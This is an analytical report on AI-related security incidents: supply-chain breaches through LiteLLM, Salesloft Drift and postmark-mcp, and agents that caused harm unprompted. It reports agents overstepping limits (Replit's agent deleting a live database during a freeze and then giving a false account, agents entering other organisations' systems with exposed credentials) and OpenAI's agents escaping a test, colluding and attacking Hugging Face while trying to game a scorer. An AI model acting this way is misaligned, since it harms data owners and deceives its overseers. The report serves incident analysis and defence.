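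Even when the denominator is clear, the wording of a question can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that run agents, 85 see something suspicious over a year, such as an email with hidden instructions. Forty of those confirm that an agent did something it shouldn't have, though most catch it in time. At 12 of the 40, data reaches the wrong person. A survey about "confirmed or suspected incidents" would report 85%, while one about breaches would report 12%.

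IBM and Verizon also define "breach" differently. IBM counts events that potentially put confidential records at risk, while Verizon requires confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party. If Fennick's agent left the customer database open on the internet for a week and nobody was known to have looked at it, IBM could count a breach, but Verizon would count only an incident. Verizon would also count only an incident if the agent deleted the database, because nothing had been disclosed.

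| Figure | Share of what | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| IBM: 13%, then 21% | Breached organisations | An incident on their own AI that led to a breach |
| IBM: 20%, then 43% | Breached organisations | Any security incident involving shadow AI |
| HiddenLayer: one in eight | Companies, or possibly AI breaches | An AI breach linked to an agent |
| HiddenLayer: 76% | Organisations | The opinion that shadow AI is a problem |
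| Verizon: 45% | Employees | Regular use of AI at work, approved or not |
| Verizon: 31% | Breaches with a known entry point, except errors and misuse | Exploitation of a software flaw, with or without AI |

In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of respondents didn't know whether their company had had an AI security breach, compared with 8% in IBM's 2025 study. IBM's respondents had all recently dealt with a breach, so they had more reason to check. Excluding "don't know" answers from the total raises the reported breach rate.

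### Do companies that hurry have more breaches?

On the web page introducing its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), IBM promises to explain why "racing to adopt agentic AI" without better security puts a company's data at risk. The year before, IBM blamed "do-it-now AI adoption". The 2025 report does not measure how quickly any organisation deployed AI, though it is plausible that haste increases risk, since companies in a hurry tend to grant broad permissions and skip tests.

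The closest evidence on whether companies that adopt AI faster have more breaches is IBM's list of 30 factors associated with higher or lower breach costs. On that list, adoption of AI tools is associated with breach costs about $194,000 above the average. This figure measures how expensive a breach is once it has happened, so it doesn't show that companies with more AI have more breaches. It also doesn't measure the speed of adoption, since a company could adopt a lot of AI slowly.

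A proper test would choose companies before anyone knew which would have a breach. Researchers would record when each company connected AI to its systems, how long it tested the AI and what access the AI had. They would then follow all the companies for a year or more and count breaches by a single definition. The companies would need to be similar in size, industry and amount of AI, because a company with 30 agents has more chances of a breach than one with two, however careful it is. They would also need similar logs. Otherwise, careful companies might appear to have more breaches because they notice more of them.

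If 2% of hasty companies and 1% of careful ones had an AI-related breach in a year, a study would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The total, about 4,600, is nearly eight times as many organisations as Ponemon recruits.

A cheaper study would start with organisations that have already had a breach. IBM's data includes about 126 that had an AI-related one. Ponemon could recruit similar organisations that had none and ask both groups how long they had tested their systems before launch. People who have been through a breach are more likely to remember having rushed, so dated records, such as the approval for each system, would be more reliable than memory.

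Neither IBM nor Verizon makes this comparison. Verizon's dataset is far larger than IBM's, but it contains only incidents, so it leaves out companies that had none. Some of the insurers that supply Verizon with cases may be better placed to make the comparison, because they know which customers never made a claim. If they asked about AI when customers applied for cover, they would also have answers from before any breach.

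## Post-incident reviews of breaches by attackers and insiders

Unlike survey totals, post-incident reviews published by the affected organisation, its investigators or an authority describe, at least in part, the causes and sequence of a single breach. In the Salesloft Drift, LiteLLM and postmark-mcp cases, attackers reached companies through a supplier or a software component. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, investigated a case in which an employee used their employer's AI assistant to prepare an attack on the employer. No outsider in any of these cases is known to have used prompt injection.

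### From Salesloft's source code to its customers' records

Salesloft makes software for sales teams, including Drift, a chat agent that customers connect to their sales records. From March to June 2025, attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies keep source code. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach*, Salesloft said the attackers downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, jobs that GitHub runs automatically. They then got into Drift's environment on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and took the OAuth tokens that let Drift use its customers' other systems.

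From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy customer records that Drift's users kept in Salesforce. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google and its security firm Mandiant, reproduces some of their queries. The attackers counted the records for accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They also listed the 20 active users who had logged in most recently and requested up to 10,000 support cases in one query. They deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs remained, so customers could still search them for traces of the theft.

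Google's analysts think the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the attackers searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers sometimes paste a password into a request for help. If Fennick had used Drift, and a water utility had once sent Fennick's support staff the login for its pump controls, the attackers could have found that login, putting the utility at risk even if it had never dealt with Salesloft.

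CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that hundreds of organisations were affected. Other reports give a figure of more than 700, which is not in the CyberScoop article or Google's advisory. Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks are among the companies that confirmed losing data.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. When Google published its advisory on 26 August, Salesloft was still indicating that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for an email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised, so companies that had checked only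 their Salesforce records also had to check every other system Drift could reach.

### Gaps in Salesloft's account

In September 2025 Salesloft said the attack started in the GitHub account, but it did not say how the attackers got into that account or moved into AWS. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft had also not explained why the tokens were in that cloud environment. Salesloft did not say when the attackers entered AWS, so its customers could not tell whether the attackers had held the tokens for a day or for two months before the first known theft.

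These gaps matter because the right fix depends on the missing details. If a developer left an AWS key in the source code, other companies should search their code for keys. If someone stole an employee's login, those companies should check how their staff sign in. Rumours can also spread when details are missing. iTnews' *Salesloft hacked via GitHub and AWS in March, Mandiant finds* suggests that the attackers tricked staff by telephone, which neither Salesloft nor Google reported. It also lists Google among the victims, although Google says it was never a Drift customer.

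It is also unclear from the accounts how long the tokens lasted. OAuth commonly uses a short-lived access token, which gives access to the data, and a longer-lived refresh token, which an application exchanges for new access tokens. Salesloft revoked both kinds. Attackers with only access tokens would probably have lost access within hours or a day. The theft went on for ten days, which suggests that they also had refresh tokens or could keep collecting new access tokens from Drift's servers.

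### Whether the Drift thefts were an AI breach

If Drift had been a chatbot that followed a fixed script, with no language model, it would still have needed access to Salesforce to record enquiries. Salesloft would still have held tokens for it, and the attackers could have used them in the same way. By that test, this was a supplier breach in which AI was incidental, and Verizon's classification of it as third-party makes sense.

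But the tokens existed only because customers had connected the product to their records. The Drift thefts are therefore fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous to let a supplier hold standing access to many companies' data, though they are weak evidence about the dangers of language models. Agents are likely to make such access more common, because an agent that settles complaints needs more connections to a company's records than a chatbot that books sales calls.

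### How a security scanner led to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers used PyPI to publish two LiteLLM releases that stole passwords and keys from the machines that installed them.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy on each new version of LiteLLM's code. The build system was not set to use a specific version of Trivy, so when attackers compromised Trivy, it downloaded and ran the compromised version. All build steps shared one environment, which also held the permanent credentials for publishing releases. Dholakia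 and Jaff believe the compromised scanner read those credentials and passed them on.

The attackers could then publish under LiteLLM's name without changing its source code. Neither release had a matching version in the project's GitHub repository. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the releases searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, which give remote access to servers. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Richard Emerson of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' investigation team, says in the team's *AI, Automation and Attacks* that someone who steals keys for AI services can also run up millions of dollars in charges.

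A mistake in the second release helped expose the attackers. The release contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file started another Python process, which ran the file again, and the processes multiplied until the machine crashed. This happened at FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM in its own product. FutureSearch says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that nobody there had chosen to install the release. It was installed as a dependency of an MCP plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor. FutureSearch reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

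Three days later, the same campaign reached a second Python package, telnyx, which developers use to add phone features to their programs. Datadog Security Labs describes both compromises as part of a longer series that had already reached Trivy, the JavaScript package registry npm, and the security company Checkmarx. Credentials stolen from one project can let the attackers publish malware through the next.

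### Conflicting download counts

The published accounts disagree about how long the LiteLLM releases were available and how many times people downloaded them.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| LiteLLM's maintainers | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| Sonatype | At least two hours | No figure |
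| Kodathala | Three hours | About 47,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the best source because PyPI runs the package registry and blocked the releases. It says the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which would be about 11:58 UTC if PyPI counts from the first release. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* puts the quarantine at 11:25, before that report. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* also supports a longer exposure window than FutureSearch gives. Sonatype, which sells software security, says its tools blocked the releases within seconds, but this protected only its own customers.

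FutureSearch took its number from PyPI's public download logs and counted only the 46 minutes, so most of the difference between its count and PyPI's comes from the length of the window. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,000 downloads a minute, and PyPI's about 780. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports 47,000 downloads over three hours, citing another company's account, but this figure appears to combine the 46-minute count with a longer window.

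A company that relied on the 40-minute estimate from LiteLLM's maintainers could miss an infected machine. If Fennick's developer had rebuilt the complaints agent at noon UTC that day, the build could have fetched a malicious release, and a search of the records up to 11:20 would have missed it. The maintainers did tell users to check any installation up to 16:00, which would have included the noon build.

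These counts don't measure the number of victims. An automated build may reinstall all its packages 50 times a day, and each installation counts as a download. FutureSearch treats 23,142 installations as 23,142 "environments", but many of these may have belonged to the same companies and lasted only minutes. The other release was less dangerous because, according to FutureSearch, its malware ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The download logs also don't record which stolen credentials anyone later used.

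Users who had set their systems to install one specific, earlier version of LiteLLM were safe. LiteLLM's official container image, which bundles the software with everything it needs to run, also used a fixed version and was unaffected. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have allowed the malicious releases to be installed.

### The mail tool with one added line

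The npm package postmark-mcp let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The security company Koi found that version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every message to an address the developer controlled. The attack needed no stolen credential, and the 15 earlier versions of the package were clean.

An assistant using the tool would have had little chance of detecting the hidden recipient. The model passed the intended recipient and text to the tool, the tool's code added the hidden recipient, and the tool then returned a confirmation that the email had been sent. Better training against prompt injection would not have helped, because the model had received no malicious instruction.

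Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. According to Koi, the developer had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and published it under the same name with the line added. When Koi contacted him, he didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. That stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines could keep forwarding mail.

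The package was less established than Koi's account suggests. Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on, and warns that such a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September, so the 15 clean versions came out within about two days. Few companies could have tested the tool for long in that time, so users probably chose it more for its familiar name than for its record.

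Koi's estimate of the damage, which it calls a "guestimate", is also shaky. Koi starts from 1,500 downloads a week, guesses that 20% were in active use, and counts each of those as a separate organisation, which gives 300. If each received 10 to 50 emails a day, 3,000 to 15,000 emails would have been stolen daily. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and some of those may have been clean versions or copies that security companies fetched for analysis. If only 2% of the total were in active use at separate organisations, there would have been about 33 victims. Neither Koi nor Postmark names any victims.

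The case confirms that one of the expected kinds of breach is practical. A published MCP mail tool copied messages to its developer, who needed only one line of code to do it. How much confidential mail he received is unknown.

### Two versions of an insider's attack

*Agentic AI in the enterprise and the autonomous actor*, a post on a personal blog, describes an insider case that it attributes to Unit 42 and dates to April 2026. According to the post, an employee used a series of prompts to make the company's assistant retrieve and package sensitive records that the employee's own account couldn't open. If accurate, this would be a real example of the confused deputy problem, similar to the case of the clerk who gets payroll figures through Fennick's assistant.

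Unit 42 describes an insider case differently in Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). The employee used the assistant to research internal systems, write a denial-of-service script, which overloads a system so that others can't use it, and fix errors in the script. Unit 42 mentions no stolen records and no access beyond the employee's own. The April date doesn't fit either, since the report was published in February and based on investigations from 2025. The blog may be describing another case, but its version remains unconfirmed.

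The two versions call for different responses. If the assistant opened records that the employee couldn't, the company should limit the assistant to the permissions of whoever is using it. In Unit 42's version, that limit might have changed nothing, because the employee may have been entitled to read every document the assistant found. In that version the assistant mainly contributed skill, and Unit 42's investigators think the employee probably couldn't have attacked the company's core systems as effectively without it. Document permissions don't stop a model from writing a script, but someone reading a log of the conversation might have noticed the script before it ran.

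The blog also says that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because the company had turned on detailed prompt logging months earlier. Unit 42's description of the case doesn't mention this. Keeping such logs would be sensible anyway, because without them an investigator may see that an assistant opened a file but not who asked for it or why.

Outsiders could use an assistant in the same way. Unit 42 warns that an intruder with a stolen login could ask it for network maps, connection guides or administrators' instructions. At Fennick, an intruder might spend a day searching shared folders for those documents, but the 2024 retrieval assistant could summarise them in a minute. It would need no more access than the employee whose login the intruder had stolen.

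### What the reviews recommend

The cases differ in how the attackers got in, but all three attacks through suppliers and components involved broad access, and two also involved permanent credentials.

| Case | What gave access | What it exposed | How it came to light | Remedies named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | OAuth tokens held by a supplier | Sales records at hundreds of companies, plus some mailboxes | Not stated | Revoke tokens, change credentials, search the data for secrets |
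| LiteLLM | Permanent publishing credentials | Secrets on machines that installed the releases | A bug crashed a user's machine | Short-lived credentials, separate build steps, fixed versions |
| postmark-mcp | A familiar name and users' trust | Every email sent through the tool | Koi's scanner | Remove the tool, change credentials sent by email, check other MCP servers |
| Unit 42's insider | The employee's access to an assistant | Information about internal systems | Not stated | Only general advice, such as tighter access and combined logs |

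Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM. Its maintainers, Dholakia and Jaff, are moving to Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that issues a temporary credential to an approved build job. FutureSearch says this would have prevented the attack, which may be slightly too strong, because the compromised scanner was already running inside the build system and might have used a temporary credential immediately if it could reach one. The maintainers will also run scanning and publishing in separate environments, which makes their plan stronger than temporary credentials alone.

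Shorter token lifetimes might have done less for Drift's customers, because an attacker inside the system that renews the tokens can take the new ones. Accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers would probably have worked better. Palo Alto Networks writes that the thefts looked like routine automation, but Larsen and colleagues list traces that should have looked odd. Many requests came through Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates, which Drift presumably had no reason to use to contact Salesforce. Some requests carried the label "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0".

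Quick detection doesn't always prevent theft. Attackers first entered Salesloft's GitHub account about five months before the company revoked the tokens, so there was time to stop them. LiteLLM's malware began stealing as soon as it ran, so PyPI's response, which took two and a half hours, came too late for anyone who had already installed it. The telnyx releases stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes even though PyPI used an automatic quarantine, which still depended on trusted researchers noticing and reporting the problem.

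PyPI recommends that companies wait before installing new releases, for example for three days. A three-day wait would easily have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. It would have been less reliable against postmark-mcp. A company installing that tool after such a wait would have got a clean version on 19 September but could have got the backdoor on 21 September, if the package was still available. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to exempt urgent ones. If every user waited, nobody's machine would have crashed on the first day, which would leave more of the detection to companies and volunteers who scan new packages.

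Unit 42 examined more than 680,000 cloud identities, including user accounts and machine identities, and found that 99% had more permissions than they needed. This supports the call for least privilege, but it doesn't help a company decide which accounts to fix first, because nearly all of them have the problem. The figure also comes from a company that sells identity security.

Unit 42 describes a Drift customer that, while investigating the theft, found nearly 100 other outside applications connected to its Salesforce records. Many were dormant or unmonitored, or belonged to people who had left. The thieves didn't need those connections, but a breach at any of the suppliers behind them could have given someone else a similar way in. A company can remove unused connections without knowing which supplier attackers will target next or waiting for a supplier to finish its investigation.

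## Post-incident reviews of harm done by agents that nobody attacked

An AI agent can wipe a company's database or publish its files during an ordinary task, with no attacker stealing data or planting instructions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found no attacker in 62 of the 72 cases of real harm it collected. Public accounts of such cases vary a lot in quality. OpenAI let outside investigators read its records after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while the main source for a smaller case may be one developer's blog post.

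### A live database deleted during a code freeze

In July 2025 a user at SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. A code freeze prohibited changes to the software, and the user had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live site's production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

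Wang and colleagues point out that the agent had a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to need a change to the database, and credentials for the production system. The rule conflicted with the task and was only text in the model's input. Because the agent had the credentials, nothing but that rule protected the data.

Development work and the live site also shared one database. Masad described the event as an agent "in development" deleting data from production. If the agent had been working on a separate copy, the same commands would have deleted only test data. A company can also enforce a freeze by removing the agent's permission to write to the database until the freeze ends. The agent would then get an error message, and the task would probably stay unfinished.

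The agent also gave a false account of what it had done. A model's report on its own work is predicted text, not a record of events. A false report can make the damage worse by delaying its discovery. If Fennick's agent deleted 400 live orders and reported a successful clean-up, staff might enter new orders for another day before a customer called about a missing pump. Restoring the previous day's backup would then lose the new orders. The database's log would have been more reliable than the agent's message.

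### A correct command with the wrong target

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform lists the systems it manages in a state file, and its "destroy" command removes everything on that list. Wang and colleagues associate the case with an old state file and classify it as an action on the wrong target.

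The developer, Alexey Grigorev, called his account *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud, according to dsr12's summary, *Developer's AWS Migration Mishap*. Grigorev considered the migration plan reasonable and traced the loss to a series of mistakes in carrying it out. The summary lists backups among the lessons, and they may account for some of the higher bill.

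Unlike in the Replit case, nobody has reported that this agent broke an explicit rule. A confirmation step might not have helped, depending on what it displayed. Grigorev might well have approved a prompt to destroy the resources in the state file, thinking it referred to the systems he had just set up. A prompt that named the live database and showed the time of its last entry would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

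### Screenshots in public view

Coding agents at more than 300 organisations made over 13,000 internal screenshots public. Glow, a company that sells security software for employees' computers, found them in 2026 and named the problem PixelLeak. The organisations included several Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI lab, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. The images showed unreleased software, client information and financial data. Screen recordings of an interface for moving money were also exposed.

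Suppose a developer at Fennick asks a coding agent to move the refund button on the complaints page. The agent changes the code and opens a pull request on GitHub so that colleagues can review the change. Reviewers usually like to see the page before and after a change, so the agent takes two screenshots, one of which happens to show a real customer's order.

A person would attach the pictures through GitHub's website, but the agent works by typed commands, which offer no way to attach an image to a pull request in a private repository. If it stored the pictures in the private repository and linked to them, reviewers would see broken images, because GitHub fetches linked images without logging in. The agent therefore creates a public repository, puts the pictures there and links to them. The pictures appear in the pull request, and the reviewers have no obvious reason to ask where they are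 stored.

Each step solves a problem left by the previous one. Glow published one agent's written reasoning for its choice. The agent had to let reviewers see the images and keep everything except one web page out of the private repository. It called a public repository "the only way to satisfy both" requirements. It had no requirement to keep the screenshots confidential, perhaps because people don't usually think to tell a developer that.

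Once a workaround succeeds, agents can repeat it. In one case, agents turned a workaround into a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a recurring job. Many agents then used the skill for every development ticket, and pictures of new features became public months before release.

In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories under a developer's own username rather than the company's GitHub account. Glow advises companies to check whether employees use personal repositories for work and to audit the accounts of former employees.

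The total may include some uploads that a person chose. Developers at about a third of the companies used gitshot, a tool for attaching screenshots from the command line, and a developer who installs such a tool has partly chosen to upload the images. It is unclear whether any outsider looked at the pictures before Glow did, so IBM could count the exposure as a breach, but Verizon probably would not.

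### Passwords sent to an AI service

NordLayer, another security vendor, used its own monitoring product to find a smaller leak. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that a quality assurance engineer had asked a coding assistant to examine software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token it needed, but the file also held production passwords and credentials for the company's human resources and business intelligence systems.

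The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the file's contents, including passwords, went to the outside AI service that ran the model. If an employee had opened the file, the passwords would have stayed on the company's computer. When the assistant came across a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords, and so exposed more passwords.

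In one session, the assistant wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them, which the article describes as a confession. The advice was sensible, but the assistant gave it only after reading the file, so it doesn't remove the need to keep the passwords somewhere else.

### Inside other organisations' systems

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, India's national cyber response agency, issued a critical advisory about AI agents that had reached live systems of Indian organisations. Several AI developers had voluntarily reported that their agents went beyond what their tasks authorised while doing research and evaluations on the internet. According to The Indian Express, the agents read business records, including personal and confidential data. They got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in configurations and public code, and through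 cloud accounts with overly broad permissions.

A senior official told the newspaper that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. CERT-In named no company, and neither developer responded to the newspaper's request for comment. One of the two affected organisations was an IT services firm in Noida that did backend work for an American company. The agents were using information from the American company and then reached the Indian firm's systems. The other affected organisation had stored important passwords in plain text.

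None of the affected organisations had noticed the access. The AI developers found every case in their own internal reviews. This may overstate how often organisations miss such access, because the advisory drew on cases that developers had volunteered. A company that caught such an agent might report an ordinary intrusion without knowing that an AI lab was behind it, so the developers' reports would tend to contain the cases that victims had missed.

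The official said the damage was limited because the developers discovered the activity and alerted the government in time. A criminal could have found the same credentials and would not have told anyone. CERT-In advises companies to search their code and configuration files for exposed credentials, which would help in both cases.

Australia's government opened an investigation in September 2026 after an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals, including statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Guardian's headline described the hacking of a healthcare database, but statistics are not patients' files, and investigators still have to establish what the agent did. If it used a sign-in saved in the browser, as Wang and colleagues reconstruct the case, its access may have looked normal from the portal's side.

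Google's Gemini accessed three real organisations in May 2026, during tests that the security company Irregular ran in a supposedly closed environment. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) relays Google's explanation that the model mistook the websites for part of the test. One fictional target shared its name with a real company. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but by then it had already logged in.

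### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off safeguards that normally block such activity. The agents got out of the test environment and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also accessed credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report.

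OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on 21 July, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and saying that the models had gone to Hugging Face for the test's solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the agents' messages and reasoning and reached a somewhat different conclusion. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

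METR traces the behaviour to impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers hadn't realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited in the required way. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could message other agents, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents probably didn't need to attack another company in order to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce answers that would pass. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, so they attacked the company to look for clues about that check. METR understands that OpenAI had never built one.

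OpenAI's earlier training may have encouraged such methods. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the tools they were supposed to use failed, and some were rewarded afterwards. One agent had to recreate a program but instead obtained the original, copied the answer and was scored as successful. Rewarding a result regardless of how the model got it makes the model more likely to use the same shortcut again.

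People at OpenAI also had chances to intervene. In May an internal team saw an agent using the shared message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

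METR's report is the most independent account of the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI controlled much of METR's access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it found no important unexplained redactions. There were more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not check OpenAI's report, so the public mostly depends on OpenAI for an account of the missed warnings.

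Few companies would run a test like this one, and OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a model it used only for internal research. But an ordinary agent can get an impossible task too. Raftari recommends giving agents an approved way to stop, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help. At Fennick, the agent should pass a complaint to a clerk if the order is no longer in the database. Otherwise the agent may keep searching other systems for the order.

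### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood its own part in it. The system that flagged the intrusion uses a language model to sort security alerts. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, it still didn't know whose agents were responsible. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

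Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and ran it on the company's own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

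According to Raftari's chronology, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the attack had ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is easy to read as a claim that OpenAI caught the attack itself.

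The first disclosures were incomplete. The Record noted that OpenAI had not said what data its agents had accessed or how long they had access. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July, after other AI executives had demanded more information, but gave no date for it. The report appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. Before then, OpenAI had disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

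Hugging Face also revised its own account of the incident. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company added findings about customer content on 27 July and later corrected the length of the campaign. On 30 July it also corrected what it had written about the involvement of third parties. A company that acted on the first notice alone would have missed some of this. But if Hugging Face had waited for a complete account before publishing, users would have gone without the first notice's warning to replace their access tokens.

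### What the cases have in common

The Medicare case is missing from the table because its investigation has yet to settle most of these points.

| Case | Access the agent used | What was shared | Check before the harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Production credentials | One database for development and live work | A written rule | The user |
| DataTalks.Club | Power to remove live systems | Probably a state file that still listed live systems | None that caught the wrong target | Presumably the developer |
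| PixelLeak | Developers' GitHub accounts | Personal and company work on one service | None reported before publication | Glow |
| CERT-In's cases | Exposed credentials and broad cloud permissions | Tests on the same internet as live systems | None reported | The AI developers |
| Hugging Face | Exposed credentials and software flaws | A message channel between agents meant to be separate | Staff could stop the test but let it continue in June | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

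In the Replit and DataTalks.Club cases, the owners had given the agents enough access to do the damage. The agents in CERT-In's cases had no permission from the organisations whose systems they entered, but the credentials worked because login systems check only whether credentials are valid, not whether the user was supposed to have them.

No account describes a person approving the specific harmful act. Replit's user had asked the agent to get such approval first, but the agent could proceed without it. In PixelLeak, the code reviewers were best placed to object, but they saw a screenshot only after the agent had published it.

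Companies usually notice a deletion because something stops working. A leak may have no visible effect on the owner, and reading someone else's records may leave only a few lines in a log. Outsiders discovered the PixelLeak images, and the developers of the agents discovered the Indian cases. Fennick would probably learn within hours if its order database vanished, but it might never learn that screenshots of the database were public unless someone looked for them.

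How soon the public heard also depended on who knew. Replit's deletion became public in the month it happened. Google initially made no announcement because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage, so Gemini's access in May became public only in September. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 test sessions, but it had left some sessions out. When it examined those, it found a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September, about eight months after the event.

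### Careless operators, or agents that miss hazards

Many of these cases look like ordinary carelessness. Someone gave Replit's agent access to live data, someone stored passwords in plain text, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. Grigorev also blames himself in his title. An experienced engineer would say that test and live systems should be separate whether a person or an agent is doing the work.

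The rival explanation is that agents miss hazards that a trained employee would know about. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer argues that every company has rules but agents "simply don't know them", because nobody has trained them as employees. NordLayer benefits from this explanation because it sells a product that monitors AI tools. But PixelLeak supports the explanation fairly well, since most developers would know not to put a client's financial data in a public repository, even if nobody had written that down.

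One way to compare the explanations is to ask whether a trained employee with the same access would have caused the same harm. At Replit, an employee who had been told repeatedly not to change anything would very likely have asked first. An employee who found another company's password during a test would probably know that using it was wrong, and possibly illegal. The DataTalks.Club case is much less clear, because people also run correct commands on the wrong system.

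The comparison is not entirely fair, since agents may have different tools or less information. A developer could have attached the screenshots through GitHub's website and avoided the choice that led to PixelLeak. Wang and colleagues also describe an assistant running on the agent program OpenClaw whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The software shortened the conversation to save space and lost that instruction, which a new employee wouldn't have forgotten just because the conversation was long. The assistant then deleted more than 200 emails.

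Employees could easily make some of the same mistakes as agents. For example, Apple's iCloud can leave an empty placeholder on a computer for a file that it stores online. A user of Anthropic's Cowork agent reported that the agent had copied such placeholders to a new location and deleted the originals, destroying the files.

The Hugging Face incident fits neither explanation completely. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical review, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that some agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. METR's evidence is better here because its researchers read the agents' reasoning, while Carreira judged mainly from what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers. These agents knew of the hazard and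 carried on, which suggests the cause was what training had rewarded. A written reminder of the rules would probably not have been enough.

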